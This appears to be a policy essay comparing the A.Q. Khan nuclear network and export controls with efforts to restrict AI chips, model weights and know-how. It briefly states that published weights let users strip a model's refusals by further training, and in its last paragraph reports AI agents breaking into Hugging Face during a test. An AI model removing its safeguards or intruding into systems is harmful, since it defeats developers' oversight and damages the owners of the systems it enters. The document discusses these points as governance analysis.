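Export licensing works on companies, because an official can refuse a German firm's application and a prosecutor can charge its director. Neither has any power over a North Korean aircraft that delivers missile parts to Pakistan and flies home with centrifuge components, as Jon's letter describes. Clary thinks that sharing the technology broke no law, because Pakistan had never joined the NPT. When a state protects the seller, other governments have to persuade it, pay it or punish it, and the United States had to weigh these options against the needs of its war in Afghanistan.

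The right response also depends on which description is true. Clary recommended helping Pakistan to vet its nuclear scientists and to pass an export control law that had existed only in draft since 2000. That help makes sense if the government had lost control of a laboratory and wants to regain it. If the government ordered the sales, the help would achieve little and sanctions would make more sense. But sanctions against a government that had been deceived would weaken the officials trying to impose order. In 2004 other states had to choose a response without knowing which description was true, and because Khan had been pardoned, no trial would produce the evidence.

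### What outsiders can check now

Khan's diaries may provide new evidence. Henderson (2021), in *What AQ Khan's Diaries Tell About Pakistan's Drive for a Nuclear Bomb*, reports reading diaries that start in 1976 and cover more than 40 years. Entries Khan wrote at the time of the deals would be stronger evidence than his statements under arrest, though he could have slanted the entries too.

Pakistan has about 170 nuclear warheads, by outside estimates, and remains outside the NPT. From 28 September to 9 October 2026 it hosted its first IAEA physical-protection review, which examines how well a country guards nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026) reports that a team of seven reviewed the country's laws and regulations and visited one site, a Karachi power reactor that closed in 2021. The team called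 the security regime "robust" and found that operators at the site were applying it properly. It also made recommendations, which the IAEA has not published (ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026)).

The mission did not cover weapons facilities, as NDTV notes, and it did not examine exports. Its favourable verdict is therefore little evidence about whether another Khan could sell centrifuge technology. Guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders, but Khan ran the laboratory and could authorise shipments himself.

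Outsiders can see more of what Pakistan buys than of what it sends abroad. Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* traces two trading companies whose customers included Khan's old laboratory and the Atomic Energy Commission, and which may have diverted goods to them. Such research relies on commercial records. A laboratory that sent drawings abroad electronically, or parts on a government aircraft, would leave no such records.

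## Denial or delay: reforms, prosecutions and the limits of supplier controls

Pakistan kept Khan away from foreign investigators, so other governments turned to reforming their export laws, strengthening inspectors' powers and prosecuting his foreign partners. How much such measures can achieve depends on whether supplier controls deny a technology, so that the buyer never gets it, or only delay it, so that the buyer gets it later and at greater cost.

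Denial and delay are hard to tell apart while a programme is running, because a delay can outlast a government's wish for the weapon. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy gas centrifuges from a West German company, but the American occupation authorities refused, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a later collection of declassified papers, mentions that Brazil had bought a number of machines some years before 1960. Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium. Four years later it agreed with Argentina, its rival, that each would inspect the other's nuclear material. Neither country built a bomb, which in Brazil's case owed more to this political settlement than to the short delay caused by the 1954 refusal.

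### The reforms after 2003

The broadest reform was UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, which obliges every UN member to outlaw private trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control exports, transit and transshipment. On paper this closed the gap that SCOPE and the Dubai companies had used, since a country now needed export controls whether or not it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution and passed an export control law that September. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010.

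UN Security Council Resolution 1540 left each government to decide what adequate controls were, and the committee that collects their reports cannot punish anyone. The resolution's main prohibitions also apply only to people who act without a state's lawful authority. They would cover Khan if he sold centrifuges behind his government's back, but would be much harder to apply if generals had ordered the sales.

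The Proliferation Security Initiative deals with goods in transit. President Bush announced it in May 2003 with ten other governments, and more than a hundred now endorse it. They undertake to search suspect ships that are in their own ports and waters or fly their own flags, but the initiative gives them no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. American officials later presented the seizure of the *BBC China* as one of its successes, but John Wolf, then the State Department's senior non-proliferation official, said it had been a separate operation. Either way, the seizure depended on sources inside the network, which no agreement among navies can supply. The initiative also does little to stop flights between two countries whose governments both want the cargo to arrive.

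In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked its members to adopt catch-all clauses, which still depend on somebody suspecting the buyer. It admitted China at about the same time. In 2008 it exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The exemption made it harder to argue to Pakistan, or anyone else, that the rules were based on conduct rather than friendship. In 2011 the group set stricter conditions for selling enrichment equipment, including a requirement that the buyer belong to the NPT.

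Inspectors already had a better instrument in the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997 in response to Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A state that accepts the protocol must declare where it makes centrifuge components, and inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples. These powers help close an old gap in inspections, which had missed equipment that contains no nuclear material. About 40 states had a protocol in force at the end of 2003, and more than 140 do now. But states can refuse it, and some accept it and later stop applying it. Iran signed one in December 2003, applied it without ratifying it, and stopped in 2006 when the IAEA's governors reported the country to the Security Council. It resumed in 2016 under the nuclear agreement and stopped again in February 2021.

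All four reforms work best against private sellers in countries whose governments want to stop them. Malaysia and South Africa fit that description fairly well after 2004. None of the four reforms would have given anyone access to Khan.

### What happened to the network's members

Courts in three countries dealt with seven of Khan's foreign associates, and Malaysia detained an eighth.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
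|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, in October 2008; the court counted his time in custody, and he did not return to prison |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Pleaded guilty in September 2007; 18 years, suspended, with three years of house arrest and the loss of several million euros |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Pleaded guilty in February 2008; 13 years, suspended |
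| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Prosecutors dropped the charges, and he became their witness |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, in September 2012 |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, in September 2012 |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | 24 months, suspended, in September 2012 |
| Buhary Syed Abu Tahir | Malaysia | About four years in detention under a security law, without trial |

The Tinner brothers' sentences were about as long as the time they had already spent in custody, so none of the eight seems to have gone to prison after a conviction. Each case had its own difficulty. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 because the prosecution had withheld files from the defence. The Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence against the Tinners, who could also point to their work for the CIA. The South African prosecutors needed Meyer's testimony and let him go free in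 exchange for it.

Criminal sentences deter people who expect to be caught fairly soon. Friedrich Tinner had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s and was sentenced in 2012. Braun and Chyba cite an estimate that the Libyan order alone brought the network about $100 million. A broker who studied these cases would see a large income, a small risk and a trial decades later. But Urs Tinner spent more than four years in custody before trial, so the cases probably deter a little more than the sentences alone suggest.

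American courts have been quicker. Asher Karni, who sent the spark gaps to Pakistan, was sentenced to three years in prison in 2005, less than two years after his arrest. Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani citizen, received 37 months in 2012 for a scheme that ran from 2005 to 2010. According to Russell and Boureston, he and his associates in the United States bought valves, switching equipment and calibration devices, gave false values and descriptions for them, and hid the buyer behind third parties and sham businesses in Dubai. Both men were middlemen for Pakistan's own programme, which continued to buy equipment without them.

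Geiges said he feared losing his job and pension if he reported the work, so the threat of a longer prison sentence would probably not have changed what he did. Legal protection and a guaranteed income for engineers who come forward would have cost very little compared with a centrifuge plant, but none of the reforms after 2003 provided them.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

All these measures assume that a state without foreign help will struggle to enrich uranium. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, disputes this in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). His argument is roughly as follows.

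1. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and what it takes to build one has not changed since.
2. The industrial skills of most countries have grown a great deal in the meantime. Tools that were state of the art in the 1950s are now ordinary, and the necessary information is public.
3. Nearly all states can therefore build such a centrifuge without foreign assistance and without materials that exporters could control.
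4. The history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries supports this, as do secret studies by the American and British governments.
5. A small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect, so other governments cannot count on finding it in time.

If these premises hold, technology controls cannot prevent proliferation, and governments have to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a barrier but that it slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. By his account, the barrier was mostly gone before Khan made his first sale.

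Most of the evidence comes from Kemp's historical survey, and accounts of it differ slightly. In *3 Questions* he mentions 21 programmes, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, the British ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, largely agrees with Kemp. His *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 of 20 states as having built enrichment facilities without outside help. On either count, about two-thirds of the countries managed without much foreign assistance. But the list includes Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries, so the average is a weaker guide to what a poor country could do in secret.

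Around 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission paid Union Carbide to find out how hard a centrifuge programme would be. According to Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive summarises, a team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the machine, make every component itself and run a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency. But the team drew on a Soviet design. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviet Union had held as a prisoner of war, had brought it out and reproduced it in Virginia. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small team can build a working cascade, but weaker evidence that it can do so without foreign knowledge.

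Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would need to build a plant, a rare attempt to measure how many years of delay secrecy provided.

| Type of country, with examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, working alone | 1964 estimate, knowing of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | about 9 years, with some imported equipment | about 7 years, with some imported equipment |
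| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

By the 1964 figures, keeping American results secret would have delayed an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. Only the least industrial countries would not have obtained the technology. Kemp in effect claims that hardly any state is still in that last group. His claim has some early support, since an American official estimated in February 1960 that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders already had the necessary skills. The 1964 figures come from a contractor's forecasts, though, and the company raised its forecasts sharply within four years, which suggests how uncertain they were.

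Kemp does not want to abolish controls. He accepts that they force a state to develop centrifuges itself and spend time correcting its mistakes, and that they hold back the spread of better ones. He also thinks they help against other routes to a bomb.

### Libya and Iran as tests

Libya had almost everything that Union Carbide thought a non-industrial country would need, yet it never had a working cascade. Kemp says that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions could not do so. He adds that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse.

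This concession matters more than Kemp allows. If some governments cannot develop a centrifuge themselves, they can get a bomb only by buying a working plant, and controls on complete plants and on the components that are hardest to make, such as the rotors that Libya never received, are aimed at those buyers. Montgomery raises another possibility, that Libya lacked a clear motive and may have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away. Nobody can separate these causes with one case, but none of them depended on Libya being unable to get the design.

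Iran fits Kemp's argument better in one respect, because its industry eventually made most of what it needed, and controls could not have taken that ability away. Montgomery goes further and argues that the network slowed its customers down. Khan had taken incomplete and inaccurate plans for a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to follow them. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, against an average of two for programmes that developed the simpler type themselves. Pakistan first enriched uranium much sooner than that, but only in small amounts and without a finished machine.

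Iran and Libya then received the difficult design, along with used and broken parts. Montgomery writes that the shared components also helped Western intelligence services, because a specialist who knew one customer's machines could recognise orders for another's. Knowledge of the system helped with the sabotage of Iran's plant, including through the Stuxnet computer virus. He concludes that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a success for non-proliferation.

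Montgomery's argument is hard to accept for Iran. The comparison with two-year programmes assumes that Iran would have chosen the simpler machine and worked on it seriously. But Iran put little effort into centrifuges until 1993, which explains its slowness at least as well as a bad design does. Simpler machines also separate less, so Iran would have had to build and hide more of them. By the time the warnings that Montgomery counts as a benefit came, Iran already had the design for the centrifuges that later filled Natanz. The argument does hold for Libya, and probably for Pakistan, which had an alternative programme.

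North Korea did better than either, and was probably making its own P-2 parts by 2009. Montgomery notes that it had earlier ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions revealed its intentions, and thinks other governments could have used this warning to constrain the programme.

### What the statistics on nuclear assistance show

Political scientists have tried to settle the matter by comparing many countries. Matthew Kroenig concluded in 2009 that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines as help with enrichment, plutonium separation or weapon design. If he is right, blocking such help prevents some states from getting the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann found in the same year that even civil nuclear cooperation agreements, such as those supplying research reactors and training, made a later weapons programme more likely, especially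 where the recipient faced a security threat.

Kroenig's finding rests on so few cases that the coding of one country can change it. He counts at least fourteen sensitive transfers between 1958 and 2002, including the Khan network's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea appears to support the finding because it received assistance and later had the bomb, but its first test used plutonium that it had made without Khan. Selection is also a problem, because a state that asks for enrichment technology usually wants a weapon already. Kroenig's analysis allows for measurable motives, such as a hostile neighbour, but a leader's determination is hard to measure.

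Montgomery argued in 2013 that assistance often does little and can even impede a programme. Governments that rely on shortcuts tend to be the least able to use them. Dictatorships built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and to succeed less often. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* disputes the link Fuhrmann draws. Miller accepts that a civil programme adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier for outsiders to notice and lets them threaten to cut off the foreign fuel and equipment that the country's reactors depend on.

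These findings are compatible because Kroenig and Fuhrmann estimate an average across very different recipients, while Montgomery explains why outcomes vary so much among them. Pakistan, with capable engineers and a strong motive, used stolen drawings to build a bomb, while Libya made a much larger purchase and achieved very little with it. A licensing office should therefore worry most about buyers that are nearly able to do the work themselves, although those buyers can also get around a refusal most easily.

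### Illicit procurement today

Governments have not stopped the trade. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice reported more than 250 cases over five years, about one a week, in which people from China, Iran, Pakistan and other countries had tried to obtain technology with military uses. Russell and Boureston, who cite the figure, note that it covers only American cases that investigators found.

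C4ADS searched more than 4 million shipment records covering four years for Pakistani companies that traded like the known buyers and had links with them. American and Japanese authorities had listed more than 100 entities, and C4ADS identified another 46 that it considered high-risk and that no government had listed. The high-risk label does not prove wrongdoing, but if even half of the 46 were buying for the nuclear programme, licensing officers were missing a substantial part of the trade. The United States has continued to add Pakistani companies to its list, most recently in large numbers in March 2025, partly for supplying nuclear work outside safeguards.

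India's buyers have less reason to hide their purchases. C4ADS identified 222 companies with contracts for Indian nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, which the NSG's exemption for India does not cover. It traced 124,089 imports by 87 of these companies between January 2017 and July 2019. Companies in NSG member states supplied 92 per cent of them, or about 3,700 shipments a month. The figure is not a count of violations, because the importers also do other business and many of the goods will have gone to ordinary customers. But with this much trade between NSG members and firms that serve unsafeguarded plants, only a small share of the shipments could be examined.

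There is some evidence that supplier controls still slow the growth of Pakistan's arsenal. C4ADS reports that in 2018 the Federation of American Scientists estimated the arsenal at 140 to 150 warheads and expected 220 to 250 by 2025. Outside estimates now put it at about 170. Controls may be part of the reason, but the forecast may also have been too high, or the government may have decided to spend its money on something else.

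### CoCom, the Cold War embargo

From 1949 to 1994, in a much larger attempt at denial, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept common lists of goods that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. They met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, under an informal agreement much like the NSG's.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), written to draw lessons for American controls on China, concludes that CoCom plainly failed to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival. It finds the evidence less clear on whether CoCom achieved the more modest aim of preserving a technical lead. Philip Hanson, whose study the paper treats as authoritative, thought the embargo had "probably" helped to delay Soviet military progress.

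Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years a decade later. The two estimates differ widely for the 1970s, perhaps because they measured different things. Mountain also had reason to defend his programme, and the later estimate helped those who wanted stricter enforcement. If the later estimate is roughly right, Soviet engineers covered about 16 years of Western progress in ten years.

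The Soviet Union got around the Western embargo with a great deal of help from spies and smugglers. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Member countries also weakened the embargo by granting thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but reconsidered when it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. With help from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, it supplied the machines to a Leningrad shipyard that made quieter submarine propellers.

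Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Its factories had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West was using newer technology. In one case, Soviet managers made a British exporter of chemical equipment rewrite its instructions to specify which way to turn a valve, how many times, and with how many hands (both).

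Galeev and Sastry judge the embargo more favourably in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*: "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Yet they too call enforcement its weak point, and describe a Soviet system in which ministries and intelligence agencies competed for the same foreign computers. Only one evasion, the Toshiba case, led to a strong American response. If waste explains most of the Soviet lag, the embargo was only partly responsible for an outcome that was good for the West.

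CoCom also caused problems that the nuclear rules have largely avoided. Its lists grew whenever relations worsened or politicians wanted to look tough, and in the 1980s the Pentagon was still restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists meant more licences to check and more quarrels with allies, whose companies lost sales. The NSG's lists are narrower, and its members mostly agree that Iran and North Korea should not have nuclear weapons. CoCom's successor since 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement, names no target country and lets each of its 42 members decide its own exports.

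### What a delay is worth

Controls have reliably achieved only delay, and its value depends on what governments do with the time. Libya's difficulties lasted long enough for American and British intelligence to enter the network and for Gaddafi to decide that he wanted better relations more than a bomb. In Iran, slow progress in the 1990s and 2000s left time to negotiate the 2015 agreement, but the American withdrawal three years later wasted part of the time that controls had gained.

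The buyer's own interest is just as important. Kemp points out that most countries able to build a bomb have chosen not to, because they value their ties with other countries more and face no pressing threat. Jenkins counts only nine states that have engaged, or are suspected of having engaged, in secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. His count leaves out the worst case, North Korea, which joined the treaty, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built the weapon. Foreign attacks stopped the programmes in Iraq and Syria, so the record is partly the result of force as well as persuasion. Even so, it suggests that most governments reconsider given enough time, but that a determined one with few foreign ties does not.

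Refusing to supply a state can also lead it to develop its own industry, as Iran did. This delays the state by years, but suppliers then have less to withhold.

The lasting effect of a delay also depends on how fast the technology improves. Nuclear weapons technology has hardly changed in decades, so a state that builds a centrifuge plant twenty years late can still make highly enriched uranium for a bomb and gains nearly everything it would have gained earlier. Electronics, by contrast, improved throughout the Cold War, so a Soviet factory that mastered a Western process five years late was making outdated goods. The embargo preserved the supplier states' lead only while they kept improving their own products.

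## Chips, weights and know-how: how AI capabilities compare with centrifuges

AI models become outdated even faster than Cold War electronics did, and a model that led the field two years ago is ordinary today. Governments and researchers who want to keep AI capabilities from other states have still borrowed much of their thinking from nuclear controls. How well this approach works depends on which part of AI they try to withhold.

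### What a supplier could withhold

A company that builds a large AI model needs thousands of AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. During training, which can take months, the chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than training needed. The company also needs know-how, such as which data to use, how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to tell when a training run is going wrong.

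Supplier states could refuse to sell chips to a third state, meaning one outside the leading suppliers. They could also forbid companies to hand over weights, or try to keep the know-how secret. The table compares chips, weights and know-how with centrifuges. The times are rough, and the one for centrifuges comes from Union Carbide's 1964 estimates.

| Question | Gas centrifuges | AI chips | Model weights | Know-how |
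|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a physical object? | Yes | Yes | No, a computer file | No, it is in people's heads and in papers |
| How many makers are there? | About 20 countries have had programmes, and many more can make parts | A few designers; one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips | A few American companies lead; Chinese and other companies publish somewhat weaker models | Thousands of people in many countries |
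| What does a copy cost? | New materials and precision work for every machine | Tens of thousands of dollars to buy one; tens of billions to build a factory | Almost nothing | Nothing for a published paper; a high salary for an expert |
| Can inspectors see it in use? | Yes, if they find the plant and get in | They can see a large data centre, but not easily what it is doing | No | No |
| How long would a buyer need to do without it? | 5 to 9 years | A decade or more to make chips, though a buyer may be able to rent them | Months to about a year, until someone publishes a similar model | Months to years |

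### Chips

Chips are the most like centrifuges, but they are easier to control in one respect. A workshop like SCOPE's in Malaysia could make centrifuge parts, but not advanced chips. Chip factories need lithography machines to print circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Smugglers can resell these chips, but a network like Khan's could not have them made in places where the rules are weak. China has far more money and engineers than Libya or Iran had, but after years of trying to replace foreign chips, it still buys some from the American company Nvidia when the US government allows it.

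But a third state may not need to own any chips, because cloud companies rent out computing time. Power companies routinely buy enrichment as a service too, but they receive only low-enriched fuel, while a cloud customer gets to use the machines themselves. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a cloud provider could easily check who its customers are, but a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several. Khan's brokers split their orders for parts in much the same way.

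Ansari, a computer engineer, lists three reasons why computing power is a better target for controls than data, algorithms or trained models. It is detectable because training uses a lot of electricity in one place, excludable because sellers can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count the calculations.

Detection is the weakest of the three. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which nobody would notice on a city's grid. The largest models now need far more, and infrared images can reveal the heat from their data centres. But an inspector cannot tell from power use whether the chips are training an AI model or simulating the climate, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Software that classifies computing work has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where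 the cloud provider cooperated and nobody tried to disguise the work. Inspectors of a centrifuge plant have a better test because they can collect uranium dust there.

Meters built into the chips could provide something similar by counting the calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to put enough into use. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips. Ansari thinks the meters don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard for the IAEA's seals.

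### Weights and know-how

Weights are much harder to control. R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. The IAEA had the same problem on a smaller scale with the Khan network's electronic files.

A copy of the weights also works immediately. Iran needed more than ten years to turn drawings into a reliable centrifuge, but someone who downloads R1 can run it the same day on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. In effect, the weights already contain the tacit knowledge, so the user does not have to acquire it.

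This advantage is limited because the holder of a copy can use and adapt the model but does not learn how to train a better one, and competitors soon release better models. Running the model for a whole country's businesses or armed forces would also take many thousands of chips. A terrorist group needs only a few, so chip controls restrict large-scale use by a state much more than misuse by a small group.

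AI know-how has spread further than centrifuge engineering did, because AI researchers have published much of their work, while the companies that built centrifuges worked under government secrecy. Even strict secrecy might not help for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that even an AI project with security like that at Los Alamos would have rivals close behind it. The Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry before it could use what its spies had learned, whereas a rival AI company that already has its chips has much less to build.

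### The case for nonproliferation on the nuclear model

The best-known proposal for applying nuclear methods to AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that widely available AI could let terrorists design biological weapons or attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. They want governments to keep such capabilities from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

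Their argument draws on controls over weapons materials. States limited the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons by restricting a few necessary inputs, and AI also has inputs that states can restrict. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three kinds of control:

- Governments should know where high-end chips are. They would license and track shipments, keep inventories, share reports of suspicious sales with allies, check that owners really scrap obsolete chips, and have chips report their location.
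- Companies and governments should protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft, including theft by insiders.
- Companies should train their models to refuse dangerous requests and should check who their customers are, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

They treat large rivals separately, expecting the United States and China to deter each other because each could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate through AI. They therefore want China as a partner in nonproliferation, arguing that every state has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. American chip controls, which mainly target China, serve a different purpose.

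Hendrycks and his co-authors compare chips with uranium, which they call "the linchpin of atomic power". The Khan case suggests that uranium is the wrong comparison, because Libya had plenty of it but lacked the means to enrich it. Elsewhere, Hendrycks and his co-authors compare chips with fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium. That comparison is closer, since few states can make fissile material and inspectors can account for it by weight.

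Quantity is a more serious problem for the analogy. Twenty smuggled centrifuges are too few for a weapons programme, but one server may be enough to misuse AI if the user already has the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. Tracking shipments could stop a pariah state from building a large data centre, but it would rarely stop a shipment of eight chips. Protection against small groups would have to come almost entirely from keeping the weights secret and from the AI companies' own safeguards. Once the weights are public, a user can remove the model's refusals by further training.

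### Objections to the analogy

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics she cites make several points:

- Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.
- AI is digital and hard to detect.
- Private companies do most of the research.
- Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.
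- AI is developing quickly and unpredictably.

These differences are real, but some matter less here than they seem to. Centrifuges and most of their components also have civil uses, and private companies made many of the parts for Khan. But the speed of change in AI has no close parallel in the nuclear case, and neither does the disagreement over its dangers, because after Hiroshima no government had to be persuaded that an atomic bomb was dangerous.

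Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. She argues that it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little support for copying any particular nuclear control.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, objects to the policy itself in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that the first model with a dangerous capability needs so much computing power that only a few developers can build it, but that better methods and cheaper chips then quickly reduce the cost of matching it. To keep the capability rare, she argues, a government would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing power and watch ever more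 people, until the policy became unworkable or authoritarian.

There is evidence to support her view. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If that trend, which has no equivalent in centrifuges, continues, the requirement will fall 64-fold in four years, so a standard that takes 10,000 chips to reach today would take about 160 of the same chips.

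Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments to use it to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software and improving defences against disease outbreaks. The buffer corresponds to the delay that supplier controls impose on nuclear programmes.

Toner's alternative is less opposed to the nuclear model than her title suggests. A company that protects its weights lengthens the buffer, and so does a government that slows chip sales. The two sides differ mainly over what happens when the buffer ends, and on that point Toner has the better argument. But her case is about misuse, and it applies less well to rivalry between large states, because the country with more chips benefits from better methods too and can run more copies of a model at any level of ability.

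How long the buffer lasts depends partly on when someone publishes a comparable model, and most of the strongest downloadable models now come from China.

### China as target and source

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them, so supplier controls can restrict only the chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

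The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Haydn Belfield, a researcher quoted by Ansari, calls these rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Chinese companies have responded partly by making efficient models and publishing them. This wins them users abroad without requiring the chips to serve those users, who run the models themselves. A third state that cannot get American models can therefore get Chinese ones for free and without anyone's permission.

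The American company OpenAI also published two open-weight models in August 2025, a month after the White House encouraged such releases in its AI plan. The White House argued that open models could become global standards and that the United States should lead in them. On this view, the Chinese and American governments each want other countries to depend on their models, whereas members of a supplier cartel cooperate to restrict supply.

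Estimates of how far the open models trail depend on the measure. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones mostly closed, so the two estimates measure nearly the same gap and probably differ because of the period and method. Both predate most of the models of 2026 and rely on test scores, which can overstate the ability of a model tuned for the tests.

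More recent judgements are less precise. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said this autumn that the United States is still ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

If the lag is between three months and a year, keeping American weights secret would withhold a given capability from a third state for about that long. Nuclear supplier controls caused delays of years. A delay of a few months could still help if software companies use it to fix the flaws a new model can find, but it would be too short for building vaccine factories.

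### Which suppliers would have to act together

A suppliers' group for chips could be small. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the design, manufacture, equipment and specialised memory, and the last four are American allies or partners. The five already coordinate some of their export rules and could form a group like the seven-member Nuclear Suppliers Group of the 1970s. It would work until China, which now uses its AI chips mainly at home, could export good ones in quantity.

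A supplier group for model weights would have to include the United States, China, France and every other country with a capable developer, because one developer outside the agreement would be enough to defeat it. Malaysia's absence from the nuclear supplier groups did less damage, since SCOPE made only some of the parts for one customer, while a single published model can supply every other state. No group could do much to withhold know-how that has already been published.

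A club of suppliers would also face the complaint that the rules protect the position of those who made them. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal is meant to answer this with a bargain like the NPT's. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict chips only for states that stay out. But states that join would depend on the suppliers' generosity, and many NPT members in the developing world have long felt that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain.

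### What the US–China dialogue has produced

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led it. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and other outlets reported. The American statement called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The next round was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

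So far the results are modest. Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into systems in either country. In one such break-in, in July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

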